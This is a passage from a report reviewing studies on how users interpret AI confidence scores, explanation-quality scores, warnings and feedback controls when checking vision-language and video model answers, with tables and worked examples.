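These were small open models working mostly on pictures of maths problems, so the result may not hold for larger models or for video. If it does hold for video, a model might report lower confidence on all questions about the order of events, but the same confidence whether or not its frames show the notebook opening. Designers can test for this by asking the same question with frames that establish the order and with frames that don't. If the confidence score is about the same both times, users can't rely on it to tell when frames are missing.

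### What people make of a score

Even a good confidence score helps only if people understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of text chatbots about confidence displays. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Another said he would use the score to judge "how much research I should put in myself". A high score on a wrong answer about a video would discourage both of them from replaying the clip.

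The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Some saw the chatbot's confidence as a label, a percentage or wording, some saw sources, and others saw no indicator. Showing confidence or sources had small effects on how people perceived the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

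Studies of AI-assisted decisions suggest that showing the AI's confidence often changes how much of its advice people accept without improving their judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted recommendations more often when the AI's confidence was high, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A user who can replay the clip may do better on those cases. The same review reports that the accuracy people observe affects acceptance more than stated confidence does. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

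High and low confidence scores can also have different effects. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and slowed people down. High confidence raised trust slightly but made performance slightly worse.

More detailed confidence scores aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates, and the others saw them for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the model more often. Marking it on steps made them do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided, so they partly relied on the display instead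 of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

### Scoring the explanation instead

The researchers behind *Believing without Seeing* don't ask the model how confident it is. They have other models score its explanation in two ways.

Visual Fidelity measures whether a second model, GPT-4o, can confirm the visual details in an explanation. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, then answers them using the image. The score is the share of questions it answers with yes.

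Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. Software hides any mention of the answer options in the explanation and turns each option into a statement. A language model then estimates how likely the explanation is to imply each statement. The score is the estimate for the answer being explained divided by the sum of the estimates for all options.

In the paper's example, a VLM has to choose whether a photograph was taken in the morning, at noon, in the afternoon or at dawn. It wrongly answers noon, explaining that there is a clock on a building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The image doesn't fully support this explanation, which has a Visual Fidelity of 0.50. The explanation also doesn't mention the time on the clock. The estimate is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to zero for the other two, so Contrastiveness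 is 0.98 divided by the total of 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29.

Contrastiveness is designed to catch omissions. An accurate description of Qwen3-VL-32B's four frames would have high Visual Fidelity, but its Contrastiveness should be low because the description would fit whether the lamp or the notebook came first. The researchers did not test video, though.

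### What the scores did for people who could not look

In the main user study, people saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image. Most groups also saw a score or a description of the explanation's quality. Participants were native English speakers in the United States with university degrees. Each judged ten answers, five of them wrong, and could say they were unsure. They earned ten cents for a correct verdict and lost ten for an incorrect one. Each version of the display had 30 participants per dataset, for a total of 300 verdicts.

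The table shows results for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. Accuracy excludes "unsure" verdicts. The last two columns were calculated for this report from the published rates, with "unsure" counted as not accepting the answer.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 78.7% | 0.52 |
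| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 69.3% | 0.49 |
| Visual Fidelity, number | 62.9% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 0.72 |
| Visual Fidelity, words | 68.6% | 45.3% | 80.0% | 0.96 |
| Contrastiveness, number | 64.1% | 56.7% | 84.7% | 0.85 |
| Contrastiveness, words | 61.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% | 0.60 |
| Both, numbers | 66.4% | 48.7% | 81.3% | 0.92 |
| Both, words | 67.2% | 46.0% | 78.7% | 0.90 |
| The two multiplied, one number | 70.2% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 1.01 |

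The combined number gave the best result. Compared with the explanation alone, it raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the share of wrong answers that people believed by 15.4 points.

Showing a random number cut the share of wrong answers people accepted by ten percentage points, but people also accepted fewer right answers. Their d', which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, therefore did not improve. With the combined score, people accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, and their d' roughly doubled. This is good evidence that the score's content helped, although each d' has a standard error of about 0.15 or more. Without the random number for comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the whole drop in accepted wrong answers to the score.

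People did about as well when the interface labelled the score "AI confidence" as when it described the same score correctly. They apparently responded to how high the number was rather than to what it measured, which fits the confusion in Warren and colleagues' interviews.

Words worked better than numbers for Visual Fidelity. The worded version showed people up to two details that the second model had confirmed and up to two that it had not. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points compared with the number, and by 4.4 points on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs. When people saw both qualities, words raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. For Contrastiveness alone, words lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The worded version there listed the other options that the explanation also supported, which may be harder to interpret than a detail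 that the image doesn't confirm.

All these gains are for people who could not check the image, so a score from a second model gave them new evidence. Someone with the video can get better evidence by replaying it. A list of unconfirmed details could show that person what to look for, but they might also rely on the list instead of looking, as people in the medical study did with the marked reasoning steps. Even with the combined score, participants accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers, so a user who relied on the score instead of replaying the clip might do worse than with no score at all.

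For video, the second model should receive more frames than the four that Qwen3-VL-32B got, with the extra frames taken from around the moments that the answer mentions. If it got only the same four, it would confirm every detail in an accurate description of them.

### Telling users about the model's limits

A designer can also explain the model's limits before people start using it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 UK adults who were not medical experts. Each person saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each shown with a model's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the training data, and a heat map of the areas that influenced the model. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

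All participants received an introduction to the system, which came in five versions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
- two examples in which it was not confident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture can greatly change the prediction

Only the last version, which disclosed a limitation, reliably changed people's trust in individual predictions, and only compared with the version without examples. Trust averaged 73.1 with the disclosure and 66.8 without examples, so people who had learned about a weakness trusted the model more. They may have seen the disclosure as honest, or may just have felt better informed. People who saw the same two examples without the disclosure did not differ reliably from either group, so the study can't show that the disclosure itself,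 rather than the examples, raised trust.

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, the distance between people's trust and each of six measures of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases those people saw. Calibration differed between the disclosure group and the group without examples on three of the six measures, and the researchers call the effects inconsistent. Because disclosure was associated with higher trust, it would improve calibration only where people had trusted the model too little.

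The study found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, most likely because participants never learned which predictions were right. Few of them could have judged that from a picture of a lesion, so more cases showed them what the scores looked like but not how often the model failed. Fifteen cases is also few to learn from. People using a video model can find its errors themselves, but only if they replay the clip.

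Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31 percent of the variation in how closely people's trust matched the model's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. The researchers conclude that people noticed how well the model did on the cases they saw. But the model performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap between trust and performance would have differed between sets even if everyone had trusted the model equally. The set explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in trust itself, and some of that may have come from the scores on the screen rather than the model's actual performance.

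### A number, a specific warning or a general one

A designer who wants to tell users that a video answer may be wrong has three main choices.

| Display | Example | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | "Confidence: 70%" | Users can check the lowest scores first | A wrong answer can have a high score, and people disagree about what the score means |
| A worded warning about this answer | "No frame shows the notebook opening" | It tells users what to replay | The software may miss the problem, and users may take the lack of a warning as approval |
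| A general warning about the model | "This model often gets the order of events wrong" | It doesn't depend on a score or a check for each answer | It doesn't show which answers about order are wrong |

A confidence score is most useful to someone with many answers to review and too little time to check them all. It can help them rank the answers even if it is poorly calibrated, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower. The designer should test whether they do on the product's own videos and questions, because a model that has learned to predict which benchmark questions are hard may not predict this well for the product's questions.

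A general warning is easy to add, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. They also cite a study in which disclaimers about a model's limits did reduce over-trust. More specific warnings can help more because they show people which kind of answer to check, such as answers about the order of events. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so at best it makes people more cautious about all of them.

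For users who have the clip, a written warning about the particular answer seems most promising, especially if it links to the moment in doubt. The evidence is indirect, because the people who benefited from words in *Believing without Seeing* could not see the visual input. The warning also needs to name a specific problem, because *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that vague hedging can make people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate.

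The warnings also have to be accurate enough to make up for the checks that users stop doing. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A user without warnings who replays 40 clips at random, and spots every error in them, catches eight errors on average. If the interface instead puts warnings on 20 answers, the user might replay only those clips. If ten of those answers are wrong, the user catches ten errors with half as many replays. If only six are wrong, the user catches fewer errors than before, even though 30% of the answers with warnings are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

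## Collecting verdicts by approval, correction or comparison across answers

The control for recording a verdict may affect how closely users check the video, because some verdicts take more work than others. For example, if the AI says "The person turned on the lamp before opening the notebook", a user who vaguely feels that something is off can answer no on a yes-or-no control. To mark the wrong word, they have to know that "before" is the problem, and to correct the answer, they have to know what happened instead.

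### Four ways to report an error

Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, compared controls of this kind. They recruited 149 people, who took part for extra credit, and removed 13 whose feedback scored below 60 percent on average. Each of the other 136 used one control throughout:

- answering yes or no (35 people)
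- marking the wrong words (31)
- replacing the wrong words (35)
- writing free text, which could also add details (35)

Participants had 30 minutes to review up to 100 short clips, each with a one-sentence description and a marker for the part of the clip it described. Half of the descriptions were right, 25 percent had one error, 15 percent had two and 10 percent were completely wrong. The researchers call the descriptions AI-generated, but they adapted them from STAR and controlled the number of errors, so the errors may not resemble those of a current model.

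To score the feedback, the researchers split each description into parts. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four parts: the person, the action, the clothes and the place. The quality score is the share of parts that the participant handled correctly, either by keeping a right part or by marking, removing or correcting a wrong one. A yes-or-no answer scored either 1 or 0. The main analysis covers only descriptions with errors. In the table, d is the size of the difference in standard deviations.

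| Comparison | Time | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking words and yes or no | Marking slower (d = 1.49) | No significant difference |
| Replacing words and yes or no | Replacing slower (d = 4.69) | No significant difference |
| Replacing words and marking words | Replacing slower (d = 3.19) | No significant difference |
| Free text and yes or no | Free text slower (d = 4.79) | Free text higher (d = 0.83) |
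| Free text and marking words | Free text slower (d = 3.29) | Free text higher (d = 0.79) |
| Free text and replacing words | No significant difference | Free text higher (d = 0.59) |

These scores don't show which control helped people notice the most errors. Free text and replaced words could score above 1 if they added accurate details, so free text may have scored highest because people wrote more. The other controls are also hard to compare because they can score the same mistake differently. If the clothes actually landed on a sofa, a participant who missed this and approved the description would score 0 with yes or no, but 0.75 with word marking, for leaving the three correct parts alone. If every description had four parts, someone who approved all the faulty ones without looking would average about 0.53 with word marking.

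If people noticed errors equally often with both controls, word marking should therefore have scored higher than yes or no because of partial credit. The study found no significant difference, so people who marked words may have missed more errors, or noticed them and marked the wrong words. A fairer comparison would score every control on whether the person signalled that anything was wrong. It would also report how often people objected to correct descriptions.

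People worked faster as the session went on, and quality fell mainly in the last quarter. It fell most for free text (d = 2.03 between the first and last quarters), which ended up below marking and replacing words. By then, people writing free text were also faster than people replacing words. Shahriari and colleagues suggest tiredness and boredom as causes. The time limit may also have mattered, because 100 clips in 30 minutes leaves 18 seconds for each, including typing. The researchers think marking and replacing words made people pay closer attention to each word, which would explain why quality varied less with those controls. This is plausible but untested, because they didn't report whether people replayed the clips.

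### What a model learned from the feedback

In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues used the feedback to train two older open video models to decide whether a description fits a clip. They trained the models on 80 clips and tested them on 10 others.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked words | 80% | 57% |
| Replaced words | 84% | 68% |
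| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results here. Yes-or-no feedback took people the least time, and it did about as well as marked words in one model and better in the other. The best control for training a model may therefore differ from the one that helps people notice the most errors.

These accuracies are also weak evidence about what the models learned. The prompt included the person's feedback, apparently even during testing. With yes-or-no feedback, the prompt stated that the user had answered no, so the model could be right just by repeating that verdict. The results may reflect how often people were right and how well a model can use their comments, rather than how well it learned to check a video. The test also used only ten clips, so the ranking could easily change with different clips.

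The researchers also had a language model, Llama 3, turn the shorter feedback into full sentences. Video-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68 to 82 percent when the feedback consisted of replaced words, but fell from 65 to 26 percent when it consisted of yes-or-no answers. A bare no leaves out what the clip shows, so Llama 3 often made up a plausible correction. A product that collects only thumbs down would also lack this information.

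Giving feedback can also change what people think of the system. Shahriari and colleagues cite an experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan in which people who corrected a simulated object detector trusted it less and thought it was less accurate, even when it improved. In another study they cite, by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect forecast if they could adjust it slightly. Adding a correction control to a trust study may therefore change the trust it is meant to measure.

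### Criticising a draft instead of rewriting it

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people critique a model's captions instead of approving them as they stand or rewriting them themselves. A trained person explains in writing what is wrong with a draft caption and what the video shows instead. The model then rewrites the caption, and the person edits the critique until the caption is right. Clips of about six seconds get separate captions for subjects, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work, about 400 words in all.

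In one example, the draft says that a diver's legs are bent and that the dive ends with a splash. The critique points out that his legs stay straight, that he flips in mid-air to face the camera, and that the video goes on to show him under water. The draft omitted the last two details, and people often missed omissions in VLMs' explanations of still images. Other critiques correct an aircraft's direction of flight and the number of skaters on a rink.

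The skating example also shows why people need to check the whole revision. The critique corrected the number of skaters from three to four and what some of them wore. The revised caption included those corrections, but it also changed the stripes on the first skater's leggings from two to three, which was not part of the critique. Someone who reread only the passages they had criticised would have missed this change, whether or not three is right.

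The people doing this work were far better prepared than most users. More than 600 people applied, about 20 became critique writers and about eight became reviewers, who check every critique and caption. Training took six weeks to three months. Critique writers earn a bonus for accurate work and lose pay if reviewers find too many errors, while reviewers earn more for valid corrections. Both groups therefore have a reason to look closely, whereas the participants in the feedback study had no stake in how well the model performed.

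Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate captions from 1 to 5, where 5 means that nothing needs changing.

| Captions | Overall rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Written by crowdworkers | 3.2 | 110 words |
| Drafted by a model, not revised | 3.9 | 395 words |
| Revised after critiques | 5.0 | 405 words |

Writing from scratch and critiquing a draft both took about 15 minutes per video, but critiquing produced much longer and apparently better captions. However, the crowdworkers were untrained and had only a one-line instruction. A fair test would compare critiquing with the same experts writing captions alone, and the researchers didn't report that comparison. The model also based its drafts on features that trained people had already labelled on a separate platform, and the 15 minutes don't seem to include that work. The raters came from the researchers' own team of annotators,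 so a perfect score from them isn't independent evidence that no errors remained.

The paper doesn't give the share of the draft's errors that people caught. The reviewers' effect on training is indirect evidence that the first annotators left some behind. A model trained on critiques from before the review preferred the revised caption to the draft in 73.1 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.8 percent after training on reviewed critiques. (The test captions came from the same reviewed data, which may have favoured the second model.)

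The researchers also introduced different faults into the critiques to see which mattered most. The same score fell to 67.2 percent when critiques named the error but not the fix, to 56.6 percent when they left out a needed correction, and to 47.1 percent, about chance, when they contained a false one. Accuracy and completeness therefore affected this score more than including the fix did, which is a reason to have a second person check the feedback before training on it.

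People may leave out the correction if the interface doesn't require one. In MM-RLHF, an earlier collection of feedback on models' answers about videos, annotators said what was wrong without giving the right answer in 90 percent of the critiques that Cen and colleagues analysed. In two collections of feedback on text, the figures were 47 and 49 percent. The annotators for these collections only had to criticise the output, whereas Cen and colleagues' annotators had to keep working on their critique until it produced a correct caption.

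### A grid of answers about many objects

All these controls deal with one description at a time. *IKIWISI* ("I Know It When I See It"; Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) instead shows many of a model's answers together so that people can judge the model. Its grid has a row for each object the user chooses and a column for each still frame from a video, with up to 16 of each. A cell is green if the model reported the object in that frame and red if it did not, so the colours show the model's answers, whether or not they are right.

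Users can also add objects they know are absent from the video, which Islam and colleagues call spy objects. Any green cell in a spy object's row is a false positive. Here is an invented grid for a street scene, with a turnstile as the spy object.

| Object | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Frame 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
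| White cane | Green | Green | Red | Green | Green | Green |
| Crosswalk | Red | Red | Red | Green | Green | Red |
| Turnstile (planted) | Red | Green | Red | Red | Red | Red |

The user knows without looking at the frame that the green cell for the turnstile is wrong. The single red cell for the cane stands out, so the user checks frame 3 and finds the person still holding the cane. For the crosswalk, the user compares the frames just before and after the colour changes and finds that the answers are right. The car's row is all green, which makes it look reliable even if the car is gone in frames 5 and 6. A user who checks only the first two frames won't notice those two errors.

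Participants in the study used similar shortcuts. They often checked only the first one or two cells of a single-colour row, and they looked at the edges of a block of odd cells more than at its middle. The paper is inconsistent about single odd cells, reporting that they drew everyone's attention but also that some participants disregarded one or two in an otherwise uniform row. A checkerboard pattern quickly convinced people that a model was bad, and several participants heavily penalised models whose answers changed between nearly identical frames.

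A grid like this tests consistency more directly than accuracy. A model that never recognises a crosswalk would produce a uniform red row, and participants tended to see uniform rows as a good sign before properly checking them. Planted objects expose a model that reports objects too often, but not one that keeps missing them. To catch missed objects, users could add objects that they know appear in some frames and not in others, which some participants considered a better test.

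A grid might also show users when the frames don't contain enough information to answer a question. If the rows were "lamp on" and "notebook open", both should be red, red, green, green across Qwen3-VL-32B's four frames. The user could then see that both changes happened between the second and third frames, so the frames don't show which came first. But Islam and colleagues tested only whether objects were present, not actions or their order.

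### How well the ratings matched measured accuracy

The 15 participants were 12 graduate students, two professors and an engineer. Seven were experts in machine learning or computer vision. Each participant rated five models on five video segments per model, for 375 ratings in all. Three of the models were real: GPV-1, BLIP and GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could take images. The fourth was a coin flip for each cell, and the fifth was the researchers' own labels. Participants didn't know which was which. The videos showed routes that blind people walk, and the researchers had labelled 90 relevant objects in each frame.

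Participants rated each model's reliability from 0 to 100 percent, and Islam and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct greens ÷ (2 × correct greens + wrong greens + wrong reds)

In the invented grid, 11 green cells are correct, three green cells are wrong (the turnstile and the car's last two cells) and one red cell is wrong, so the F1 is 22 ÷ 26, or 0.85.

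The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generous each person was and put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The coin flipper got the lowest median rating, 0.32, and the researchers' labels got the highest, 0.73. Experts and non-experts did about equally well. For the three real models, F1 accounted for 90 percent of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.90). But this figure seems to rest on only three median ratings, one per model, and three points would fit that well by chance about 20 percent of the time. BLIP's ratings did not differ reliably from those of either of the other two real models.

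The researchers also calculated F1 for just the objects each participant had chosen. Without the coin flipper, these scores accounted for 83 percent of the variation in ratings. That figure again uses medians, which hide how much individual ratings vary. The study therefore gives good evidence that people can tell a random model from a perfect one, and some evidence that they can rank models in between. It doesn't show that a rating of 80 percent means an F1 of 0.8, because the researchers had rescaled the ratings.

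### Judging the model or catching one wrong answer

Someone can rate a model's overall performance accurately and still miss many of its wrong answers. In the invented grid, a user who checked only the most suspicious cells would find two of the four errors, but could still rate the model at 80 or 90 percent, close to its F1 of 0.85.

The gap is wider in a full grid of 256 cells. Suppose that 26 of them (about 10 percent) are wrong, and a user checks 40 cells at random. On average, the user will find four errors, which correctly suggests that about 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 23 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish this model from one that answers by coin flip. But the other 22 errors remain undetected. IKIWISI's users don't choose cells at random, so they may find more errors if the errors stand out, or fewer if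 the errors are in uniform rows.

The difference arises because users can judge a model's overall accuracy from a sample of its answers, but can catch an error only by checking the answer that contains it. A user who knows that a model is right nine times out of ten still doesn't know whether its answer about the lamp is wrong. Users who correctly decide that a model is good may even check its answers less.

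Conversely, a user who replays the clip and finds that the notebook opened first has caught the error but knows little about how often the model is wrong. If they replay only the clips they already doubt, they may find many errors and conclude that the model is worse than it is.

IKIWISI could support a study of both abilities. Its users can click a cell to change an answer they think is wrong, and the researchers had the correct label for every cell. If every participant had to correct the grid before rating the model, researchers could compare each person's rating with the share of wrong cells they found. In the published study, corrections were optional and the results concern the ratings.

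### Which control suits which purpose

The studies support different controls for different jobs, though none of them compared all the controls on the same task.

| Purpose | Control | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often people catch wrong answers | Yes or no, for both right and wrong answers | A no may be for the wrong reason |
| Find out which part of an answer is wrong | Marking words, or the nodes and edges of a scene graph | Someone who marks nothing may not have looked |
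| Produce an accurate description | A critique, a rewrite by the model and a check by a second person | The rewrite may change details that were right |
| Collect details the answer left out | Free text, in short sessions | Quality may fall as the session goes on |
| Train a model | Corrections that say what the video shows | The model may learn errors that reviewers missed |
| Choose a model for a certain kind of video | A grid with planted objects | Consistent errors look reliable |

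For an interface that measures how many errors people catch, the best starting point is a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is correct. Both verdicts take one click, whereas the other controls make approving easier than objecting. The interface can then ask people who answered no to mark the wrong word or the moment in the clip that contradicts the answer, which would separate those who found the error from those who only suspected one.

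The follow-up question brings back some of the imbalance, because people may learn that answering yes gets them to the next clip sooner. An interface could also ask for the supporting moment after a random share of yes verdicts. Either answer could then require people to find a moment in the clip, but these studies did not test whether that would make them look more closely.
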